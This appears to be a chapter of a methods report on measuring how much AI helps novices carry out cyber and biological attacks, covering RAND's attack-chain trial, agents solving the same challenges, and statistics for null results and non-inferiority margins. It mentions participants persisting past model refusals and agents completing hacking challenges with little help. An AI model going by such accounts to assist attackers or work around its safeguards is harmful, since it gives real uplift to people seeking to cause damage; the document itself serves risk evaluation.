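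Substitute endpoints provide stronger evidence when they show little or no benefit. If precise measurements found that AI did not help novices answer practical questions or get further in a protocol, AI would be unlikely to greatly increase their success in the laboratory. A large gain on question sets, however, is compatible with anything from no laboratory benefit to a substantial one. Zhang and colleagues found such a gain with models from 2025, so question sets can no longer provide reassurance that the laboratory benefit is small. Only trials that measure completed work can determine how much of the gain carries over to the laboratory.

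## Cyber trials: attack chains, skill groups and results that age

Researchers can measure completed work more easily in hacking than in the wet laboratory, because volunteers can attempt a whole task on a computer in a day. The usual format is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text, the flag, as proof. An attack chain is a sequence of such steps, each depending on the one before. In RAND's trial of three attack chains, hardly anyone completed the harder ones. Within a month of publishing that result, some of the same researchers reported that newer AI tools could solve all of them.

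### RAND's 157 participants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomized trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI and the rest could not. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours, according to RAND's follow-up report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

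Estimated uplift in completing the three chains was generally not statistically significant in any skill group. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster, but these speedups were not significant either.

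An even split of 157 people gives arms of 78 and 79. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and a base rate of 20%, arms of that size have 80% power to detect a rise of about 18 percentage points. If half of each arm were novices, a comparison among novices alone would need a rise of about 25 points for the same power. It would detect a true rise from 20% to 38% little more than half the time. Even if AI enabled nearly one in five novices to complete the chain, a trial of this size could easily report no significant effect among them.

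Participants in the AI arm also used models with their ordinary safeguards in place. Half had at least one query refused, and 40% of that half (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. As in RAND's earlier trial of written attack plans, the estimates could therefore be too low for an attacker with an unrestricted model.

### When nobody succeeds

Suppose nobody in an arm of 78 completes an attack chain. The observed success rate is zero, so the usual formula for its standard error, √[p(1 − p)/n], also gives zero. This understates the uncertainty, because a small true success rate could easily produce 78 failures.

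If each person succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so the bound is roughly:

upper bound = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 78 people it gives 3/78, or 3.8%, which matches the exact calculation to one decimal place. The approximation is slightly too high for very small groups, so the table uses exact values.

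| People, all of whom fail | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 78 | 3.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The bound applies to the people who attempted the chain. If only half of the 78 were novices and all of them failed, the bound for novices would be 7.4%. A single success among the 78 would raise the bound for the whole arm from 3.8% to 5.9%.

If the chatbots had enabled one person in ten to complete a hard chain, the chance of 78 failures would be about 1 in 3,700, so the result is strong evidence against a success rate that high. But a rate at the upper bound of 3.8% would still mean 38 successful attackers for every 1,000 who tried, so whether the bound is reassuring depends on how many people would try.

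The risk ratio is even less certain than the success rate. With no successes in either arm, it is zero divided by zero, and the data put no upper limit on it. If AI raised the success rate thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3%, about one in twelve trials with arms of this size would still record no successes in either arm. Dividing the participants into skill groups makes this floor effect worse.

### Whether novices gain more

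RAND's 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants differ by 13 points. Each of these estimates has its own error, and the errors combine:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two uplifts. Suppose each of the four groups had 39 people, and AI raised the completion rate from 20% to 38% among novices and from 50% to 55% among technical participants. The standard errors of the uplifts are then 10.1 and 11.3 points. The difference between the uplifts is 13 points, with a standard error of 15.1 points and a 95% interval from −17 to 43 points. Technical participants could have gained as much as 17 points more than novices, or novices as much as 43 points more than technical participants.

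The standard errors are smallest if nobody in the control arm completed the chain and the two skill groups had the ideal relative sizes. Even then, the 13-point difference is only about 1.9 standard errors, just under the 1.96 that a two-sided test at the 5% level requires. That case is also implausible, since technical participants should complete the easiest chain at least occasionally without AI. The gains of 18 and 5 points therefore do not support a claim that novices benefit more. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence as limited and say only that it may indicate the skill-levelling seen in other studies.

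Detecting a difference in uplift between two equally sized skill groups takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall uplift, if the difference is as large as the overall uplift. Splitting the trial in half doubles the variance of each group's estimated uplift, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. With the completion rates in the illustration, a trial would need about 330 people in each arm of each skill group, or more than 1,300 in total, for 80% power in a one-sided test.

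A larger gain in percentage points may also reflect only where each group started. If AI raised novices from 40% to 58% and technical participants from 90% to 95%, the gains would again be 18 and 5 points. Yet the odds ratio would be about 2.1 in both groups, and the technical participants would have gained fewer points because they had less room to improve. Researchers should therefore decide in advance whether to compare differences, ratios or odds.

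The best-known claim that AI narrows the skill gap between novices and experts in cyber comes from an experiment on reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its compiled form. *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, studied 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts in 2024 and 2025. Each participant worked on two programs and had an AI assistant for one of them, chosen at random. Participants then explained in writing how to retrieve the flag, and two researchers independently scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

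The main measure was score divided by time taken. Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded figures (p = 0.03). Experts' gain was small and not statistically significant. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.06 for novices without AI, but that seems to be their average across all sessions, with and without AI, because the scores quoted beside it match the combined averages.

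Basque and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that AI narrows the expertise gap. A significant gain for novices and a non-significant gain for experts do not show that the gains differ. The reported gain for novices was a Cliff's delta of 0.38, meaning that a randomly chosen session with AI beat a randomly chosen session without it 69% of the time, ignoring ties. With 24 sessions in each condition, the standard error is about 0.17. Even if the experts had gained nothing, the difference between the groups would be 0.38 with a standard error of about 0.24, which is 1.6 standard errors and gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11.

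Like the paper's tests, this calculation treats a participant's two sessions as independent. Comparing each participant's session with AI to their session without it could be more precise. The finding that novices with AI matched experts has a similar weakness. It rests on the lack of a significant difference, but with 24 people per group, the test had 80% power only for a difference of about 0.47, roughly what the paper classifies as large.

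Points per minute also favor speed over thoroughness. Someone who scores 2 points in ten minutes and then stops has a rate of 0.20, while someone who solves the whole program in an hour, for 8 points, has a rate of only 0.13. The experiment is good evidence that AI helped novices understand programs faster, but it doesn't show whether more of them could have carried out an attack.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a second study of novices, measured how far they got in eight hacking tasks suited to unskilled attackers. Che, Poveda and colleagues recorded 101 attempts by 38 people, who worked either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Those with the code completed 0.88 more steps on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). In a separate analysis that combined the effects on the eight tasks, a participant with the code would outperform one without it an estimated 59% of the time.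 The interval for that estimate, 46% to 72%, includes the 50% expected if the code made no difference, which Che and colleagues attribute to the small number of tasks.

They also report that weaker performers benefited most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. If "weaker" means a low score without AI, chance alone would produce some of this gain. Suppose a person's scores in two sessions have a correlation of 0.5 and AI has no effect. People who score one standard deviation below average without AI will, on average, score only half a standard deviation below average with it, because some of them were unlucky in the session without AI. A fair analysis would sort people by a separate test taken beforehand and make the same comparison among people who work twice without AI.

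The three studies are compatible because they measured different endpoints. Basque and colleagues measured understanding, Che and colleagues measured steps, and RAND measured complete attack chains. In each study, as in Active Site's laboratory trial, the clearest sign that AI helped novices was partial progress. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave novices some of the basic skills, or the motivation, to continue.

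### Speed among people who finish

RAND's speed ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 compare only people who completed a challenge. Completion, like attendance in Active Site's trial, comes after random assignment and may depend on AI. The people who finish can therefore differ in kind between the two arms.

In an invented trial with 100 people in each arm and an eight-hour limit, 20 skilled people in the control arm finish in an average of three hours. The equivalent 20 in the AI arm finish in two hours, and another 20 in that arm, who would have failed without AI, finish in seven.

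| | Finishers | Average time among finishers | Average time for everyone, counting non-finishers as eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 20 | 3.0 hours | 7.0 hours |
| AI arm | 40 | 4.5 hours | 6.6 hours |

If only finishers are counted, AI seems to slow people down by half, although it harmed nobody's performance and doubled the number of successes. The bias can also go the other way. Suppose ten control participants finish in two hours and another ten in six. In the AI arm, ten also finish in two hours, but bad advice from a chatbot causes the ten slower participants to fail. Finishers average four hours in the control arm and two in the AI arm, so AI seems to double their speed although it has only prevented successes.

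On RAND's easiest chain, AI increased the share of novices who finished. If the additional finishers were slow, the ratio of 2.2 understates how much AI speeds up novices who would have finished anyway. The ratio could instead be too high if refusals or bad advice made slower participants give up. Comparing it with the 1.4 for technical participants is even less reliable, because the selection of finishers may differ between the two groups.

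Counting all participants, as in the last column of the table, keeps the randomized comparison intact. But the result combines how many participants succeeded with how quickly they did, as does the average number of days without success that Hong and colleagues calculated.

Researchers can calculate limits for AI's effect on speed alone if they assume that AI never causes a failure by someone who would otherwise have finished. In the example, 20 of the 40 finishers in the AI arm would then have finished without AI, but researchers cannot tell which 20. If they are the fastest 20, they took two hours and AI made them 1.5 times as fast. If they are the slowest 20, they took seven hours and AI made them less than half as fast. Limits this wide are of little use, but they narrow when AI adds few finishers.

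The same selection can affect comparisons of later steps in a chain. Suppose 40 of 100 control participants pass the first step and half of them pass the second. In the AI arm, the equivalent 40 people pass the first step and 60% of them pass the second, while 30 weaker people also pass the first step and 20% of them pass the second. AI has helped both groups, yet the success rate among those who reach the second step falls from 50% to 43%. This would make AI look useful for getting started and useless afterwards, so researchers need to rule out this selection effect before concluding that the benefit is mostly onboarding. They can count the whole arm at every step or start everyone at the later step. The second option would also suit Aguirre and colleagues' recommendation to concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

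Results from a hacking competition called NeuroGrid fit this account. Of the teams that attempted a challenge, 73% of the 120 with AI agents solved at least one, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026). Among teams that solved at least one, those with AI were marginally slower on average, but the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human teams. AI would produce this pattern if it added many slow teams to the group that solved a challenge, but the teams were not randomized, so other differences between them could also explain it.

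### Large comparisons without random assignment

NeuroGrid's sample is much larger than that of any trial in this section, and the 27-point difference in the share of teams that solved something has a 95% interval of only about 18 to 36 points. But that interval covers only chance variation, and more teams would not remove the bias from people choosing their own arm.

There is direct evidence that strong teams adopt AI more often. In a 2026 competition on the same platform, Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) points out that the teams using AI were those that least needed help. These figures are consistent with a large benefit from AI, but also with no benefit if the best teams would have won anyway.

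The headline comparison between the best teams at NeuroGrid also favors the human-only group because it had eight times as many teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but if the two groups were equally good, the best team overall would be a human-only one 89% of the time (958 of 1,078 teams). The AI advantage in solve rates also shrank from 3.2 times across the whole field to 1.69 times among the top 5%. If this means the top 5% of each group, the comparison includes six AI teams.

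*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports an earlier trial by Meta, the developer of the Llama models, that had controlled conditions but tested everyone in the same order. In it, 31 security experts and 31 technical employees without security expertise spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and Llama 3 405B. Researchers recorded how many of four phases each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

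Like Zhang and colleagues, Meta compared each person's results with and without the model, which is valuable with only 31 people in each skill group. However, everyone had the model in the second hour, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of practice, fatigue and any difference in difficulty between the challenges. If practice alone raised completion by 10 points, those 10 points would be counted as an effect of the model, and recruiting more people would not correct the error. Basque and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing both the order of the programs and which one came with AI.

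Meta's participants were also a selected group. Of 141 volunteers, 97 were eligible, 85 had a scheduled session and 62 completed both hours. If people who struggled in the first hour were more likely to drop out, the results describe the more persistent volunteers.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares participants in a live university competition who were given an AI assistant with autonomous agents attempting the same challenges, so it does not measure uplift over people without AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) follows one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent framework. A single case can show that something is possible, but it cannot separate the tool's effect from the student's talent.

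A control condition also keeps researchers from blaming AI for errors that people also make without it. The paper on the reverse-engineering experiment records misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 written explanations, ten from people with AI and ten from people without it. It traces only three invented vulnerabilities to the AI's suggestions. However, EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the experiment, writes in its summary that AI suggestions led participants to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions.

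### AI agents solve the same challenges

On June 25, 2026, four weeks after the trial report, RAND published results from AI agents given the same challenges. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a program that lets a model write and run commands itself. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts without meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only when processes stalled.

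This work had no randomly assigned participants, so it was not a second human trial. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without expertise. That is plausible because the human contribution was so small, but the people typing the prompts were researchers who knew the challenges. A trial with novices would also include people who fail to install the program or stop too early.

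A few successful runs don't show how reliable the agents are, just as a few failures don't rule out a small success rate. If an agent ran three chains once each and solved all three, its true success rate could be as low as 37% at the 95% level. Even that would be a large change from nearly universal failure, and at this price an attacker could try again. Repeated runs only count as independent evidence if researchers reset the target each time. In RAND's tests, one model used progress that another had already made, which saved time and money.

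If agents are this reliable in the hands of novices, an uplift trial would need very few people. If all five people with an agent succeeded and all five without one failed, Fisher's exact test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.4%. But the trial would then have a ceiling effect. When nearly everyone with AI succeeds, a trial can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend tests with active defenders, who can detect an intruder and respond. They also note that challenges with passive targets leave out any help that AI gives to defenders.

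The follow-up changed both the models and the way participants used them, so it cannot separate their effects. The newer models may be much better at hacking. The chatbot format may also have held participants back in 2025, since they had to choose what to ask, copy commands and recognise errors. If so, the original trial underestimated how much the 2025 models could help a novice with a better tool. Researchers could test this by running the older models as agents, or by giving new participants the 2026 models as chatbots.

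### Why a null result ages

The confidence interval from an uplift trial applies only to the models tested. RAND's result holds for models available by August 2025, with their safeguards, used as chatbots for eight hours by people of the kind RAND recruited. Participants with the same skills could get a different result if any of the other conditions changed, even if the original trial had no errors.

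AISI's measurements suggest how quickly the first condition changes. Its cyber time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete alone with a stated reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since exceeded the projections. Over the about nine months between August 2025 and the publication of RAND's trial, the horizon would roughly double at the slower rate and nearly quadruple at the faster one. A longer horizon does not translate directly into uplift for novices, but it makes an old null result harder to rely on.

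Even with the same model, the result can depend on how much computing an attacker pays for. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack and the other a 7-step one. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, and had not levelled off at the largest budgets. A trial in which people message a chatbot for a day covers only a small part of that range of budgets.

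AISI reported that by May 2026 a later version of Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of these simulated attacks. In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had autonomously compromised a hardened simulated company network called Zero Energy. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network's designers had planted no attack path in it. These tests involved models alone, so they do not measure uplift, but they show that RAND's participants had much weaker tools than some attackers could have a year later.

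Outdated null results matter because, as Paskov and colleagues write, uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about deployment and governance. A null result is more useful for judging older models than newer ones. If a new model gave novices little help in a trial, an older, weaker one used in the same way would probably not help them much either. A large uplift is less likely to disappear when better models arrive, although tighter safeguards and fixes to vulnerabilities can reduce it.

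The control arm's results can stay useful for longer. RAND's trial found that people without AI almost never completed the harder chains in eight hours, which is why the agents' success is so informative. If most control participants had succeeded, an agent that solved the same chains would have made attacks faster and more convenient but enabled few new attackers.

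## When a null result rules out a dangerous effect

Active Site's laboratory trial, RAND's cyber trial and the two early planning trials all showed no significant difference in their main comparisons. A reader might conclude from such a result that researchers found no significant effect, that the effect is small, or that it is below a dangerous level. A trial can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

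### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose researchers agree in advance that an uplift of 10 percentage points would be dangerous, then run four trials. All the numbers are invented.

| People per arm | Success, control arm | Success, AI arm | 90% interval for the difference | Significant effect? | 10-point uplift excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 20% | −21 to 21 points | No | No |
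| 200 | 20% | 20% | −7 to 7 points | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 20% | 23% | 1 to 5 points | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 20% | 32% | 5 to 19 points | Yes | No |

The trial with 20 people per arm measured no difference, but its data are compatible with twice the dangerous uplift. The trial with 2,000 people per arm found a real effect and showed that it was below the agreed limit. A trial rules out a dangerous effect when the upper end of its confidence interval is below that limit, even if the interval excludes zero and the effect is therefore statistically significant.

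To show that an effect is small, a trial needs an interval that contains only small effects, and someone has to decide what counts as small. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. Their data support this if the increase is measured in percentage points, because the interval ends at 6.9, but not if it is measured as a ratio, because the success rate could have doubled.

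Medical researchers used to regularly claim that two treatments were equivalent because a test for a difference was not significant. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers made this mistake. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit fixed in advance.

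### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Most trials are superiority trials, in which researchers start from the hypothesis that two treatments work equally well and look for evidence against it. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that this approach does not suit researchers who expect little or no difference, for example between a simpler operation and the standard one.

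No finite trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal, so researchers choose a margin, usually written Δ. They call the treatments equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. According to *Through the looking glass*, manufacturers use equivalence trials to show that a generic drug matches the original or that batches of a vaccine are consistent. A non-inferiority trial checks only that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test, which needs fewer participants for the same power.

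In a misuse trial, the harmful direction is upwards, because success is the danger. If M is the largest tolerable uplift, the hypotheses are:

- starting hypothesis: success rate in the AI arm − success rate in the control arm ≥ M
- claim to establish: success rate in the AI arm − success rate in the control arm < M

Researchers fix M before the trial, then calculate a 90% confidence interval from the results and check whether its upper end is below M. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so this is a one-sided test at the 5% level. Using a 95% interval instead makes the test stricter, at the 2.5% level.

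A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof by treating the model as dangerous until the data show otherwise. A tiny sample will almost never clear the model under this design, whereas a developer who runs a superiority trial with a tiny sample will usually find no effect, and the model will still count as harmless. The two kinds of error also switch, so a false positive now means declaring a dangerous model safe, and the significance level limits how often that happens.

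For Active Site's primary endpoint, the upper limit of the 90% interval is about 5.4 percentage points as a difference and about 2.2 as a ratio. The trial would therefore have passed a test with a margin of 10 percentage points but failed one with a margin of a doubling.

A badly run trial can pass a non-inferiority test because of its faults. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 40%, but half the control arm secretly uses it. The control arm's rate rises to 30%, and a trial with 500 people per arm would typically measure an uplift of 10 points, with the upper end of the 90% interval just under 15. With a margin of 15 points, the researchers would wrongly conclude that the uplift is below 15 points, when it is actually 20. Secret AI use in the control arm reduces the trial's ability to detect a real difference, which clinical researchers call assay sensitivity. Participants in the AI arm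 who barely use the AI also reduce it, because they shrink the measured difference too.

A claim of safety should hold both for everyone assigned to an arm and for those who followed the study plan. In Active Site's trial, two of the 77 people in the AI arm left within 48 hours without using the models. The upper end of the 95% interval is 6.9 points for everyone assigned and 8.2 points for participants who attended nearly all the sessions, partly because that group is smaller. Both figures are below a 10-point margin, so the conclusion for that margin holds in both analyses.

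*Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* describes a Bayesian alternative. A Bayes factor is how many times as probable the data are under one hypothesis as under another. In its simplest form, it compares two specific pairs of success rates, as in the earlier comparison, which gave only weak evidence against a doubling from 4% to 8% in Active Site's trial.

### Where the margin comes from

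Researchers have to choose the margin, because statistics cannot determine it. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes the choice as a judgement about what is important, and requires researchers to justify it before the trial. Drug researchers at least have a starting point, because earlier trials have usually compared the standard drug with a placebo. The margin should be smaller than the standard drug's lowest plausible benefit in those trials, so that a new drug that passes is better than a placebo.

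Misuse trials have no such reference point. A margin would have to come from an estimate of how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow, and all three are highly uncertain. Because of that uncertainty, researchers have reason to set the margin and publish their reasoning before the results arrive. If they choose the margin afterwards, they can make almost any result look reassuring by setting it just above the upper end of the interval. Active Site's trial was a superiority trial, so nobody can claim that it passed a preset safety test, but its interval is still informative.

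*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon researchers and their partners, set criteria in advance. The study tested whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group wrote plans with the model and another with a search engine. A third wrote plans with a search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one.

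Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans. This rule sensibly prevents a large but noisy difference from being treated as an established danger. But it requires proof only that uplift is material, so failing to meet it does not show that uplift is small. Uplift in the other three fields could have fallen short because it was small or because the scores varied too much. A reader could conclude that uplift in those fields was below the size threshold only if the upper ends of the intervals were below it too.

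### How the base rate drives the cost

If the margin is a risk ratio R and AI truly makes no difference, the number of people needed is approximately:

n per arm = (z for the significance level + z for power)² × 2(1 − p) / [p × (ln R)²]

Here p is the base rate and ln R is the natural logarithm of the margin. The formula uses the logarithm because the chance error of a ratio is roughly symmetrical on that scale. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power and a margin of a doubling, the formula becomes 25.7 × (1 − p)/p. This gives about 26 people per arm at a base rate of 50%, and about 364 at Active Site's 6.6%.

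| Base rate | What a doubling adds | People per arm to exclude a doubling | People per arm to exclude a 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 26 | 309 |
| 20% | 20 points | 103 | 198 |
| 10% | 10 points | 232 | 111 |
| 6.6% | 6.6 points | 364 | 76 |

The last two columns show that when fewer people succeed without AI, a doubling is harder to exclude but a 10-point rise is easier. A doubling from 50% would mean that everyone in the AI arm succeeds, which is easy to exclude, while a doubling from 6.6% is a difference of only a few people. A 10-point rise is easier to exclude at low success rates because yes-or-no results vary least when success is rare. With about 76 people per arm, Active Site's trial had roughly an 80% chance of excluding a 10-point rise if AI made no difference, but only about a 30% chance of excluding a doubling.

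These sample sizes assume that AI has no effect. If AI increases the success rate by 30%, the true effect is closer to the doubling that the trial must exclude, and excluding it from a base rate of 6.6% takes about 830 people per arm instead of 364. Developers who expect a modest, tolerable benefit therefore need much larger trials to show that it is tolerable.

How reassuring a null result looks can depend on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or a difference, as two results from the same 153 people show. For cell culture, the 95% intervals extend to a ratio of 1.62 and a difference of 28 percentage points. For the whole core sequence, they extend to a ratio of 2.62 but a difference of only 6.9 points. The cell culture result looks more reassuring as a ratio, but the number of additional successful attackers depends on the difference: 28 points would mean 280 more successes per 1,000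 people, and 6.9 points would mean 69.

Readers also can't use the observed base rate to convert the upper limit for the ratio into the upper limit for the difference. That would give 6.6% × 2.62 = 17.3%, a rise of nearly 11 points, which the interval for the difference excludes. High ratios are plausible only if the true base rate is below 6.6%. For instance, a rise from 4% to 10% is a ratio of 2.5 and a difference of 6 points, which fits both intervals.

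### What each trial rules in or out

The table applies this reading to the main trials. "Ruled out" means an effect lies above the 95% interval, and "ruled in" means the whole interval lies above zero effect.

| Trial | Sample | Endpoint | Estimate | 95% interval | Ruled in or out | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams | Plan viability, 1–9 | −0.22 points | −1.25 to 0.80 | Out: average gain above 0.8 points | Smaller gains |
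| OpenAI, experts | 50 people | Accuracy of answers, 1–10 | +0.88 points | At widest −0.2 to 1.9 (inferred) | Out: gains above 1.9 points, if the inference is right | No effect, or a gain of nearly 2 points |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 153 people | All three laboratory tasks | −1.4 percentage points; ratio 0.79 | −9.9 to 6.9; 0.24 to 2.62 | Out: more than 6.9 points, or a ratio above 2.62 | A doubling |
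| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 153 people | One laboratory task | +13.6 percentage points; ratio 1.25 | −1.8 to 28.1; 0.97 to 1.62 | Out: a ratio above 1.62 | No effect, or a rise of 28 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | Odds ratio 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 | In: at least a doubling of accuracy from 5% | Effect on laboratory work |
| Aguirre and colleagues, easiest chain | 157 people in all | Complete attack chain | +18 percentage points (novices); +5 (technical) | **No interval in RAND's summary** | Nothing | Benefit, harm or no effect |
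| Che and colleagues | 38 people, 101 attempts | Steps completed | +0.88 steps | 0.16 to 1.71 | In: some gain; out: more than 1.71 steps | Effect on complete attacks |
| Basque and colleagues, novices | 24 people | Points per minute | Cliff's delta 0.38 | About 0.05 to 0.71 (calculated) | In: faster understanding of programs | Effect on complete attacks |

The interval for RAND's cyber trial is missing, but an example shows roughly how wide it might be. If 39 novices per arm attempted the easiest chain and 20% of those without AI completed it, the interval around the 18-point gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. That result would not be statistically significant, but it would be compatible with a very large uplift. The table omits Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview because an interval can't be calculated from its average scores alone.

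The table excludes one further laboratory study because it was a pilot, meant to test a method and find problems. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked people to carry out a complex but common procedure with either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1. A pilot's result should not be treated as a limit on uplift, whatever that result is.

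The trials that establish a benefit measured answers, steps or speed. Only Active Site's trial gives a usable upper limit for the effect on completed work. That limit rules out a large percentage-point rise in the completion rate, but not a doubling. Each limit applies only to the models tested, and the AI agents that Sperisen and colleagues used have already made RAND's result out of date.

### From volunteers to attackers

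*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result without overstating it. For Active Site, it would read roughly as follows: among novices with eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, access to mid-2025 AI changed completion of the core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with the internet alone. Claims about other people, models or settings need additional evidence. Using this result to estimate the risk of an attack requires assuming that volunteers resemble attackers, that the average participant represents the most capable ones, and that a single attempt represents many.

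Paskov and colleagues warn that a study's results may not generalise if the people recruited differ from the people relevant to the decision, and most of the studies they discussed recruited whoever was easy to reach. Active Site's volunteers were mainly students from the Boston area, and nearly nine in ten came from scientific or technical fields. They scored about one standard deviation above the population average on a test of non-verbal reasoning. They also received laboratory space and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

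In these respects, the volunteers probably did better than a typical untrained attacker would. But they worked alone, could not ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined group could spend a year on the project and recruit a biologist. These differences affect both arms, so they change the base rate as well as the uplift, and nobody knows whether the estimated uplift is too high or too low. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

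A trial estimates the average effect, but an attack needs only one capable person. Suppose AI took one novice in twenty from certain failure to certain success and did nothing for anyone else. The average success rate would rise by 5 percentage points, which is within Active Site's interval. The trial therefore cannot rule out an effect this large on a small minority of people.

Researchers can look for such people by testing whether AI's effect varies with a separately measured trait. Hong and colleagues did this for cell culture and found no significant variation with reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI. But this null result also has a wide interval. For each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability, the odds ratio for AI's effect could be multiplied by anything from 0.39 to 2.27, so AI could help stronger participants much less or much more than weaker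 ones.

Participants' skill at using AI also matters. One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR that a trial measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it. Two-fifths of the participants in Active Site's AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. McCaslin and colleagues report that most people interviewed on the subject thought participants should have AI training or experience if a study is meant to show a model's maximum capability. If they have neither, the upper limit describes what ordinary users got from the model, and people outside the trial may find better ways to use it months after release.

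The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. A trial measures AI's effect only on the chance of success, because everyone who enrols is asked to try. If AI encouraged 3,000 people to try instead of 1,000 and left the chance of success at 0.1%, the expected number of successes would rise from one to three, but even a perfectly precise trial would find no uplift.

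This possibility is realistic in hacking because motivation may explain part of the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that companies prepare for more persistent attackers.

### When success is very rare

Now suppose AI does change the chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.3%. Two-tenths of a percentage point sounds negligible, and in a single attempt it nearly is. Its importance depends on how many attempts people make:

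| Attempts | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Chance of at least one without AI | Chance of at least one with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 63% | 95% |

Over 1,000 attempts, AI adds two expected successes. Society could absorb two more stolen passwords, but two more epidemics would be a catastrophe. The last two columns of the table assume that attempts succeed or fail independently. If one person who lacks an essential skill makes all 1,000 attempts, repetition helps little, and the chance of at least one success is much lower than in the table.

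To detect this rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the sample-size formula gives:

n per arm = 6.18 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.997) / 0.002² ≈ 6,200

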